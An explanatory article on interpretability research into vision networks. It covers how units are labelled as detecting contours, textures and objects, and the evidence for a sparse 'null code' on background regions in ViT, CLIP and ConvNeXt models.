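# Do vision networks have to represent image features? The evidence on internal codes that do not

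## Vision networks, hidden units and the idea of an image feature

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes a picture as input and computes something about it, such as which of a thousand kinds of object it shows. A stack of layers sits between the pixels and the answer, and each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. Each position in these layers is a hidden unit, and the number it holds for a given picture is its activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations stand for. For vision networks, their working assumption has nearly always been that activations stand for things in the picture, such as a contour, a stretch of fur or a wheel.

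*A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks* (Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers often assume, without saying so, that vision networks represent image features. It also reports a single, nearly fixed activation pattern, or "null code", that appears on backgrounds and other uninformative regions, whatever those regions look like. This pattern does not seem to fit the assumption. Whether vision networks have to represent image features depends on how a network stores a picture, and even more on what "feature" means.

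### From pixels to vectors

Most vision networks follow one of two designs. The older is the convolutional network, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour planes. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the crop. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Negative sums become zero, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and a normalisation step evens out the contrast. The result is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers, one per filter. Each grid is called a channel or a feature map, and the second name assumes that the grid represents an image feature. Later layers do much the same to the channels from the layer before, and the last few layers combine the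 results into a list of class probabilities.

One can also read this block of numbers by location, collecting the values of all channels at each location into one vector. Robinson and colleagues did this with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network whose third and longest stage keeps a 14 by 14 grid of locations, giving 196 vectors per image.

The vision transformer gets to 196 vectors more directly, by cutting the image into squares (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector with $D$ entries (768 in the Base model), called the patch's token. The model then adds a learned position embedding to every token, since the later layers have no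 other record of where a patch was. It also puts one extra token in front, the CLS token, which belongs to no patch and is the only token the final classifier takes as input.

In between, the Base model has 12 layers, and each one updates the tokens $\mathbf{z}$ in two steps:

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

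MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Because the weights add up to one, a head must attend to at least one token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a two-layer network with 3,072 hidden units that processes each token separately.

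The "+" terms mean that each step adds its output to the existing vector. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A large value that one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

LN is layer normalisation, which *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced. It rescales each token on its own, without reference to the other tokens. In the notation of *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), every entry $x_i$ becomes

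$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of that one vector and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant; a learned gain and shift follow. This has an odd side effect. Take a vector of 768 entries, half of them 1 and half −1. Normalisation leaves it as it is. Now set one entry to 100. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 3.7, and all the other entries shrink to roughly a quarter of their former size. A single extreme value can thus drown out whatever else the token holds, at least as far as the next attention or MLP step is concerned.

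### Where the assumption comes from

The idea that a unit stands for something in the picture predates vision networks. It comes from the receptive field, whose history *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* recounts. Sherrington used the term for the area of skin where a stimulus could set off a reflex. Hartline applied it to vision, to mean the area of the retina that must receive light before a given nerve fibre fires. Kuffler then found concentric "on" and "off" zones inside these areas. In the late 1950s Hubel and Wiesel, who worked in Kuffler's laboratory, recorded from the visual cortex of cats and, as *Wider Than the Sky* describes, found cells that responded to lines at particular angles. They proposed a hierarchy in which early stages respond to simple properties and later stages to more complex ones.

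Researchers built this hierarchy into computer models. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, note that deep networks closely resemble two classical models of the visual cortex, the Neocognitron (1982) and HMax (1999). Units in low layers have small receptive fields and depend on the exact position of a pattern. Units in higher layers have larger fields and respond to more specific patterns, whose exact position matters less. Yuille and Liu suggest thinking of the weights as a "dictionary of templates", but concede that the studies behind this picture "remain fairly impressionistic".

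Many of those studies consist of pictures. First-layer filters act on pixels, so they can be printed as small images. For higher layers, Zeiler and Fergus mapped activations back to pixels. They fed an image to the network, set every activation in a layer to zero except one, and ran the layers in reverse until they had a pattern of pixels. The patterns looked like corners in the second layer and like dog faces or whole keyboards in higher layers, which did much to make the feature reading seem obvious. The weak point, according to the survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), is that the interpretation usually rests on visual inspection by the people who invented the method.

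### The methods that rest on it

Robinson and colleagues trace several common techniques to the assumption, including the first three below. Unit labelling and the usual way of interpreting a sparse autoencoder belong in the same group.

- To find strongly activating images, researchers run a large image collection through the network, keep the pictures or crops on which one unit responds most (Zeiler and Fergus showed nine per unit) and look for what they have in common.
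- To synthesise an image for a unit, they start from some picture and adjust its pixels step by step, along the gradient, so as to push the unit's activation as high as possible.
- A saliency map is a heat map over the input, which variants of backpropagation produce by tracing an output or activation back to the pixels that affect it most.
- Unit labelling, in the version of Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, marks the image regions where a unit is in the top 0.5 per cent of its activations, compares them with annotated regions for 1,197 visual concepts, and names the unit after the concept with the best overlap, provided the overlap passes a threshold.
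- A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary; Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, for example, trained one with 24,576 entries on 768-entry tokens and let about 30 entries be active per token.

The autoencoder differs slightly from the other cases. Its training makes no reference to objects or textures, because the loss only rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries. People introduce the assumption afterwards, when they look at the patches on which an entry fires and name it something like "dog".

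### Three things a feature can be

The word "feature" can refer to part of a network or part of its input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four parts of a network that interpretability papers call features: a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry of a learned dictionary and a component of a circuit. But people also call a curve or a dog snout in the input a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy to separate the two senses. The vehicle of a representation is the internal signal, and its content is the outside condition that the signal represents. An image feature, in the content sense, is a property of the picture to which some unit or direction responds. The dispute over null codes is about content, as nobody doubts that the vehicle exists.

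Content, though, can still mean at least three things.

The narrowest meaning of "image feature" is a property of a patch, such as containing grass, a vertical edge, or part of an ear. A broader meaning is a property of the whole image, such as showing a dog or having been taken indoors. Ro and colleagues show that the two are easily confused, because a dictionary entry may be labelled "dog" whether it gathers evidence from the entire animal or responds to a local texture such as fur. The loosest meaning is any quantity that varies with the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider this definition ("any function of the input") in *Toy Models of Superposition* and find that it doesn't fit what they are after. By that definition, "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat".

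Now put the question again for each meaning.

If a feature is a property of the patch, training does not obviously require a network to keep one in every token. In a transformer classifier with a CLS token, the training loss depends only on the final CLS token, so a patch token affects the loss only through its influence on other tokens via attention. Once later layers no longer use the texture of a square of sky, the token for that square can lose the texture without increasing the loss. Some tokens must still retain local information for a while, or the network could not classify anything. Tokens are also only loosely tied to their patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found attention heads in the lowest layers that already drew on most of the image.

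A network that recognises dogs has to compute something that correlates with the presence of a dog anywhere in the image. Even a background token that retains no information about its own patch could help store this, but only measurements on the tokens can show which ones do.

In the loosest sense, a unit represents an image feature if its activation varies with the input. Vision networks do have to represent features in this sense, but the answer is useless because every non-constant unit qualifies, even in a network with random weights.

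More careful definitions do not remove the difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires that a feature be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" some concept. If "uninformative region" is an acceptable concept, a null code could qualify, given evidence that it affects the output. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that some features may concern the network's own computation or output, and that it is a mistake to read them all as descriptions of the input. On that view, a null code might be a signal to later layers about how to treat a region, rather than a description of how the region looks.

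Much therefore depends on whether "uninformative" is a property of the picture. The same patch can be non-diagnostic in one task and decisive in another. You can learn little about a dog's breed from a square of water behind it, but Yuille and Liu recall that in Caltech101, an early image collection, fish were easy to detect because they were the only objects with water behind them. "Non-diagnostic" describes a relation between a region, the rest of the image and the classes the network has to tell apart, so it is much closer to the whole-image meaning than to the patch meaning.

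### One vector on sixty patches

In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a large dog on grass, with a strip of sky above. Of the 196 patches, 35 are grass and 25 are sky. At some middle layer, all 60 of these background patches have the same vector, and the other 136 have vectors that differ from one another.

None of the 60 vectors carries any information about whether it came from grass or from sky. Someone given one of them can do no better than always guess "grass", which is right 35 times out of 60. Zeiler and Fergus found a unit in their fifth layer that was also active on background, but it was an ordinary feature detector because, by their account, grass excited it. Its top images seemed to have little in common until the projections showed that it responded to the grass behind the objects.

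When the 60 identical vectors are plotted on the 14 by 14 grid, the empty squares form a coarse but recognisable outline of the dog. If the dog moves to the left, the plot changes but the vector stays the same. There are about $2^{170}$ ways to choose 60 squares out of 196, so such a map could in principle carry up to about 170 bits. Real silhouettes carry far fewer because background squares lie next to each other, but the amount is still well above zero. A code's position can therefore be informative even when the code is "feature-free", meaning that its content carries no information about the patch it sits on.

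Whether the next layer can use the dog's outline depends on the design. In a convolutional network, the filters run over the grid itself, so the next layer can read the outline directly. A transformer's attention and MLP steps treat the tokens as an unordered set, and a token's position survives only inside its vector. If the 60 vectors were exactly equal, they would hold no positions, and shuffling them among their slots would not change the output for any other token. The transformer could then get the outline only from the 136 remaining tokens, which may still carry their positions. A plot of the code on a grid shows the dog in both cases, which is a reason for some care in treating such a plot as information the network uses. Real codes are only nearly constant, however, so small differences between the copies could preserve the positions.

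Ro and colleagues tested how closely placement follows the object for high-norm tokens, a few patch tokens whose vectors are far longer than the rest and which tend to appear in plain background. They took two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch in each direction, so that the shared squares contained identical pixels. They then measured how far the CLS token's attention would have to move across the grid to turn one crop's map into the other's. In the smallest of their three models, a version of CLIP (a network that learns to match pictures with captions) with a 14 by 14 grid, the distance was about 2.5 patch widths for ordinary tokens and 5.4 for high-norm ones. Part of that gap may come from the measure itself, since moving one of a few isolated spots adds more to the distance than slightly changing a broad map. The shift also gives every patch a new position embedding. Even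 so, the content of a square evidently does not determine whether it gets a high-norm token, and a few spots that move this much will not trace a silhouette. The map comes much closer to the invented example in ConvNeXt, where Robinson and colleagues saw the null code at what seemed to be all background locations.

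## Evidence that hidden units respond to contours, textures and objects

The evidence that networks represent image features is fairly strong, at least for convolutional networks, which makes the null code harder to accept. Much of this evidence comes from unit labelling, for which *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a score instead of a researcher's visual judgement.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

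Network Dissection names a unit after the concept whose labelled areas best overlap the regions where the unit is most active. The labels come from the Broden dataset, which merges five older collections and covers objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and most other labels apply to single pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

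For each unit, Bau and colleagues set the threshold for its top 0.5 per cent of activations once, over all locations in all Broden images. The unit's activation map is coarser than the labels, so they enlarge it by interpolation before they mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask. For each concept they then count the pixels in the mask ($n_{\text{mask}}$), the pixels with that label ($n_{\text{label}}$) and the pixels that are in both ($n_{\text{both}}$), and compute the intersection over union (IoU):

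$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{mask}} + n_{\text{label}} - n_{\text{both}}}$$

The counts cover all images that have at least one label of the same category as the concept. The unit gets the name of the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. A score of 1 would mean that the mask and label coincide everywhere. The cutoff is lenient, since a mask and a labelled region of equal size reach 0.04 when they share about 8 per cent of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The best bus and aeroplane units in two of the deeper networks, ResNet and DenseNet, scored above 0.25.

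### How many units get a label

Zhou and colleagues compared these labels with human judgement in AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, trained in this case to distinguish 205 kinds of scene. Online raters described the image patches that activated each unit most, and other raters voted on whether each description fitted. For units whose descriptions passed the vote, raters also judged the label from Network Dissection.

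| Layer | Units | Description accepted | None accepted | Colour units | Texture units | Object units | Approval of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 59% | 41% | 36 | 19 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 49% | 51% | 45 | 53 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 64% | 36% | 44 | 64 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 67% | 33% | 19 | 72 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 76% | 24% | 12 | 23 | 114 | 71% |

Units in the early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, and units in the later layers mostly to objects, much as Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy would suggest. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) found the same trend in two layers of VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network than AlexNet. But between a quarter and a half of the units in each AlexNet layer have no description that people accept. Automatic labelling also fails on some of the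 units that people can describe, partly because its vocabulary is too small. Broden's colour and texture labels match only a minority of the describable units in the first layer. In the fourth layer, one unit that raters associated with windows got the automatic label "chequered".

The share of units that the automatic method labels in other networks is harder to determine, because studies usually report the number of distinct concepts that match at least one unit. ResNet has the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, matched units among the 512 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to 93 concepts, made up of 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. At least 18 per cent of the units therefore have a label. The true share must be higher, since several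 concepts match more than one unit, but the count doesn't show how much higher. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units passes the cutoff, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit.

The training task also affects which detectors appear. Zhou and colleagues found almost no colour units in a network trained to colour in grey images, which makes sense because its input has no colours. When they retrained an object classifier on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 117 units in that layer whose labels changed, 47 responded to similar shapes before and after retraining, 31 to similar textures and 18 to similar colours, so a unit labelled with an object may be responding to a simpler feature.

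### What happens without the units

Even if a unit's label fits well, the network may not use the unit. To test whether it does, Bau and colleagues forced units to output zero in VGG-16, trained on 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for recognising a given scene, then measured how much zeroing units impaired recognition on new images.

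The four units most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Removing the top 20 units lowered it to 53.5 per cent, but accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed (53.3 to 52.6 per cent). Keeping only those 20 units and silencing the other 492 gave 77.7 per cent accuracy on ski resorts. Results for the other scene classes were similar on average.

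The top units for ski resorts responded to snow and mountains, which is persuasive evidence for image features. The accuracies alone would not favour image features, because the ranking selects any unit a class depends on, including units that do something quite different. Bau and colleagues also found that units with high importance for many classes tended to have higher IoU scores, which links units' labels to their use more generally. One unit's aeroplane label also held up on a different dataset. A simple threshold on the unit's activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other objects with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, though the network had never had "aeroplane" as a training label.

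Experiments on a network that generates pictures gave more vivid results. Switching off 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels from generated churches, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on "door" units added doors where a window had been, but not in the sky. Because a generator's units act before the picture exists, these results show that a few units can control an object, not that they respond to one.

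### Single units against random directions

All this assumes that single units are the right thing to label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had argued that they are not. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations in a layer, unit $i$ is its projection on the axis $e_i$, and one can just as well project on a random direction $v$ and look for the images that maximise

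$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle.$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in activation space, both in a network that reads handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. For instance, one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. The paper concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

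In Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues tested whether all directions in a layer's activation space are equally meaningful. They multiplied the activation vector of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new "unit" was a random mixture of the old ones. If all directions were equally meaningful, about as many distinct concepts should have matched a unit after the rotation as before. The number fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations caused smaller losses.

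The rotation destroys no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then $g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r)$ undoes the rotation and gives the original output. A network can also learn to use the rotated code. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the top layers of a similar AlexNet from scratch, accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Szegedy and colleagues inspected a few top images by eye and gave no count, which can show that random directions often look meaningful, but not that they are as meaningful as units. Zhou and colleagues found a mixture of units whose top images looked like a consistent set of heads, but which overlapped poorly with labelled heads over the whole dataset. Their test covers only Broden's concepts, so it shows that the axes are special with respect to that list. It would not count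 a direction for something not on the list, either before or after the rotation.

The unchanged accuracy may matter more than the lost detectors in deciding whether networks *have to* represent features. The network can make the same classifications with a fifth of the unit-level matches, so the task does not require labelled units, even though training tends to produce them. Rotation keeps every direction, so it cannot show whether the network could still do the task if no direction carried the same information.

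### Detectors that miss most of their objects

Even for a unit with a convincing label, "detector" may be too strong a word. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They compared several measures of how selective a unit is for a class $A$:

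- Precision is the share of class $A$ among the 60 images that activate the unit most. An older criterion made a unit an object detector if this exceeded 0.75.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity compares the mean activation on the class with the mean on all other images, as $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$.
- Recall at perfect precision is the share of the class that activates the unit more than any image from any other class does.
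- Maximum informedness is the highest value, over all thresholds, of recall plus specificity minus one. Recall is the share of the class above the threshold, and specificity the share of other images below it.

These measures give very different results for the same network. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units scored above 0.9 on mean selectivity, but only 14 did so on precision. The highest recall at perfect precision for any unit was 0.08. Mean selectivity seems the least trustworthy of the four measures, since one unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

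One unit in the first fully connected layer has a precision of 0.98 as a detector of Monarch butterflies, meaning that 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show Monarchs. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 of them do not activate the unit at all. A lower threshold, chosen to maximise informedness (0.82), catches most of the Monarchs, but about 99 per cent of the images above it show something else. Gale and colleagues found no unit for which this proportion was below 96 per cent, and concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

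The false-alarm figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because other images outnumber Monarchs by 580 to one and even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms. An informedness of 0.82 implies that at least 82 per cent of Monarchs exceed the threshold and at most 18 per cent of other images do. The unit is no use for finding Monarchs on its own, but its activation carries a good deal of information about whether an image shows one. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other images. Their result is evidence against naming units after objects, but little evidence against the claim that units respond to image features.

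They also checked units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses. For the two best units in VGG-16, with an IoU of 0.15, buses made up 45 and 53 of the top 100 images, far above chance but fewer than one would expect from a bus detector. The highest-scoring bus unit in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had no buses in its top 100. Some of the mismatch between the labels and the top images may come from the change of dataset, because the labels were based on images from Broden.

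In a further experiment, volunteers looked at synthetic images for individual AlexNet units and said whether the images had a concrete object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of viewers said yes for 4.3 per cent of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, compared with 59.3 per cent of the output units. Different instructions explain much of the gap between this 4.3 per cent and the 76 per cent of fifth-layer units in the table above. The raters for Network Dissection could describe a unit by its colour or texture, whereas Gale and colleagues told theirs to answer "no" in such cases. The Network Dissection raters also saw real patches rather than synthetic images.

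### Units that respond to several things

A unit can also fail as a detector because it responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the images that strongly activate a unit and synthesised one picture per group. One AlexNet unit responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. They suggest it might represent "something underwater", but could not determine whether it represents that idea or a mixture. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a unit that responds to both doughnuts and carrots, for which a common idea is harder to find. Different units can also respond to the same feature, and *VisionLogic* (2025) describes two that both pick out fox ears.

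Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each unit, so it hides such cases. A common explanation for them is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units and therefore spreads them over overlapping directions. If so, some combinations of units should be easier to understand than any unit alone, but they would have to be chosen carefully, whereas the rotation test used random ones.

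Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. They chose 80 units from a ResNet50 and took the 300 images that activated each one most. They computed ten directions from the activations on these images using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few non-negative patterns. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

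Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction, nine that activated it weakly, and two further images, and had to pick the one that belonged with the strong group. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Of the 560 people recruited, the analysis covers 138, 133 and 122 in three experiments:

| Experiment | Single units | Distributed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
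| Weak images from similar object classes where possible | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Natural images combined with synthetic ones | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Directions had a statistically significant advantage each time, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Removing a direction also lowered the network's score for an image more than removing a single unit did, except in the earliest block of layers.

It is less clear how much this shows about whether participants understood the units. If all the weak images show monkeys, a participant can correctly reject the query with a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. The second experiment was meant to prevent this, but Colin and colleagues think it only partly succeeded. They regard the score as a measure of the visual coherence of a set of images and a loose proxy for interpretability. The selection also somewhat favours directions, because each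 one is the most common of ten patterns in a unit's top images, so its examples should be more uniform. The experiment did not test the other nine patterns.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) proposes controlling for the shortcut by replacing the strongly activating examples with images that contain little information about the feature. The accuracy of people who rely on the original examples should then fall to chance.

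### Why these methods would miss a feature-free code

Newer work has mostly made labelling cheaper and the labels more detailed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the estimated cost of a large human comparison of five labelling methods from $108,000 to $720, and found that Linear Explanations, which describes a unit by a weighted combination of concepts, did best. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) improves labels by adding images that resemble the top examples but activate the unit only weakly. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose and refine descriptions, and also covers vision transformers. Human studies can still be very small. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) started with 21 participants and asked them about just two sparse autoencoder entries, which took 25 minutes on average.

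None of these methods can show that a unit does something other than respond to a visual property. LINE defines labelling as a function that gives every unit a human-interpretable description. Network Dissection can leave a unit unlabelled, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this happens whenever the right concept is missing from Broden. The method therefore couldn't distinguish a unit that responds to a texture nobody has named from one that helps mark uninformative regions, or from a register neuron, one of the few units that create high-norm tokens in some vision transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the general point that concepts that matter to a model but fit no human category remain underexplored.

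A longer list of concepts would not enable Network Dissection to identify codes that cover much of an image. Suppose Broden had a label for "uninformative background" that covered half the pixels in every image. A unit's mask covers about 0.5 per cent of the pixels in the dataset. Even if the whole mask fell on background, the overlap would be about 0.5 divided by 50, or 0.01, a quarter of the overlap required for a label. The method suits things that are rare and activate a unit strongly. A code that covers a third or half of every picture is not rare, and it may not be the unit's strongest response.

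Top images have a similar problem. If a unit has nearly the same value on images of grass, sky and a white wall, tiny differences determine which rank highest. A viewer might call the top images incoherent or conclude that the unit is polysemantic. In Colin and colleagues' task, the unit would count as ambiguous if participants scored low, and as a clear visual feature if they scored high, perhaps because they noticed the plain backgrounds. Contrastive examples could help in principle. If only one of two similar patches of grass carried the code, "grass" would be a poor label for it. But the next step in the method would still be to look for a better visual description.

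The quarter of fifth-layer AlexNet units without an accepted description is therefore very weak evidence about how common feature-free codes are. Those units may be polysemantic, or respond to something that is hard to put into words. Labelled units are no better as evidence, because a unit can respond most strongly to dogs, be labelled "dog", and still take the same moderate value on every patch of background, as part of a pattern that involves many other units. Detecting such a pattern requires comparing whole activation vectors from different locations, including those where no unit is near its maximum.

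## Activation statistics: one shared code for uninformative regions

Robinson and colleagues looked for codes that unit labelling would miss by comparing whole activation vectors from every part of the image, without using a list of concepts or top images. They measured how the numbers in each vector were distributed, then checked where in the image the unusual vectors were.

### Four networks and one statistic

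Three of the four networks are transformers. ViT is the Base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues with 16-pixel patches, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. ViT-CLIP has the same design but was trained on images and their captions. The Compact Convolutional Transformer (CCT) is smaller, makes its tokens with convolutional layers, and pools all of them at the end instead of using a CLS token. The fourth network is ConvNeXt, and the main analysis covers the 27 blocks of its third stage.

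Robinson and colleagues took their test images from Microsoft COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They used 500 images for ViT-CLIP and the first 24 for most analyses of the other networks. For ViT-CLIP, the 24 images showed the same trends as all 500. In a 12-layer transformer with 196 patch tokens, 24 images give 56,448 vectors, but these are far from independent because each layer only adds to the vectors of the layer before. For claims about what kinds of region carry the code, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 24 than to 56,448.

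The statistic is kurtosis. For a vector with $D$ entries $x_i$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$k = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3.$$

Subtracting 3 makes $k$ zero for a normal distribution. Some papers don't subtract it, so their value for a normal distribution is 3. Because of the fourth power, a few large entries dominate the sum. A vector of 768 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, has a $k$ of −2. If one entry changes to 100, $k$ rises to about 658, and no vector of that length can exceed 763. If $m$ entries are equally large and the rest are close to zero, $k$ is roughly $768/m - 3$, so eight dominant entries give about 93.

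Kurtosis measures a relative kind of sparsity, in which most entries are small compared with a few others. Sparsity usually means that most entries are exactly zero, which is not the case in these networks. Kurtosis does not depend on the vector's norm, since multiplying every entry by ten leaves $k$ unchanged, or on which entries are large. Two vectors can therefore both have high kurtosis without sharing a pattern, and neither has to be a high-norm token.

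### The five observations

In all four networks, some vectors abruptly become very sparse at a middle depth. In ConvNeXt this happens at around block 9 of 27.

Second, the values of $k$ form two separate peaks. In ViT-CLIP, each layer has two peaks once the sparse vectors have appeared, so a token either has the pattern or does not. In ConvNeXt, each block has a single peak, and two appear only when all the blocks are pooled. Those two peaks probably come from mixing early blocks with late ones, not from two kinds of location. If so, the code in ConvNeXt is more like a quantity that varies gradually across the picture than a pattern that is either present or absent, and how sharply a map of it outlines the object depends partly on the colour scale.

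Third, the sparse vectors stay at the same locations from layer to layer, and these locations are backgrounds or other parts of the image that seem to carry little information about the object. This stability is partly expected, because large values persist in the residual stream. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that without residual connections, extreme activations still appear in early layers but mostly do not persist through the network. The locations are harder to explain. In ConvNeXt the code seems to appear at all background locations, whereas in the transformers it appears at fewer.

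Robinson and colleagues took the sparsest vector from each image and correlated every pair. The mean correlation for ViT-CLIP was 0.996 across 500 images. It was 0.979 for CCT and 0.927 for ViT, each from 24 images and excluding the first and last layers. They then averaged each network's sparsest vectors into a "sparse code" and compared it with all the network's other vectors. The highly sparse ones all resembled it, so each network has a single such pattern.

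Two vectors can have a correlation of 0.996 because they share a few large entries, even if their other entries are unrelated. For example, if two vectors of 768 entries both have 100 in the same position and random 1s and −1s in the other 767, their correlation is about 0.93, close to the value for ViT. If the shared entry is 400, the correlation is 0.995. The statistic therefore shows that the large entries agree, but the hundreds of small entries could still differ from image to image and hold information about the picture. This is why it matters what linear probes can read from such tokens.

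### Length and the first principal component

In ViT-CLIP, sparser vectors are longer, so the null-code tokens are also high-norm tokens. Robinson and colleagues cite concurrent work that found high-norm tokens in uninformative background areas of images in three other transformers (DeiT, OpenCLIP and DINOv2). Length and sparsity are less closely related in ConvNeXt.

*Sparse null codes emerge and dominate representations in deep neural network vision* (Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues, 2024) also compares the code with the first principal component of each layer, the direction along which the layer's vectors vary most. The two were very similar in most layers after the code had appeared, and the paper calls them approximately equal in the middle and later layers of all the networks. This matters for any method that compares networks by the geometry of their activations, but it follows almost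 automatically from the size of the code. If one token in ten has an entry of 100 where the others have about 0, the variance in that dimension is 900, compared with about 1 in an ordinary dimension. The match confirms that the code is large and that its strength differs between locations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the code.

The code in ConvNeXt and the code in the transformers may not be the same phenomenon. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a massive activation as a single extreme value in one dimension of very few tokens, and an outlier feature as a dimension that is large in most tokens. In two LLaMA2 language models, no outlier feature contained massive activations. The code in ViT-CLIP looks more like a set of massive activations because it occupies a few dimensions of some tokens. ConvNeXt's code is closer to an outlier feature, since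 it lies mostly in one channel and covers the whole background.

### Which weights write and read the code

Each attention or MLP step in a transformer has input weight vectors, which determine what it picks up from a token, and output weight vectors, which determine what it can add. Robinson and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the code and every one of these vectors. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison with five copies of the code whose entries had been shuffled.

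In ViT-CLIP, both attention and MLP outputs are tuned to the code over several layers. The MLP weights also contain a few output vectors that match it very closely, so a few hidden units may account for much of it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) supports this with activations, rather than weights, from another network, DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. In that network, the extreme vectors appear after MLP steps, not attention steps. When activations were averaged over 1,000 images, fewer than 25 hidden units in layer 17 were unusually active on the patch that later had the longest vector. These units are the register neurons.

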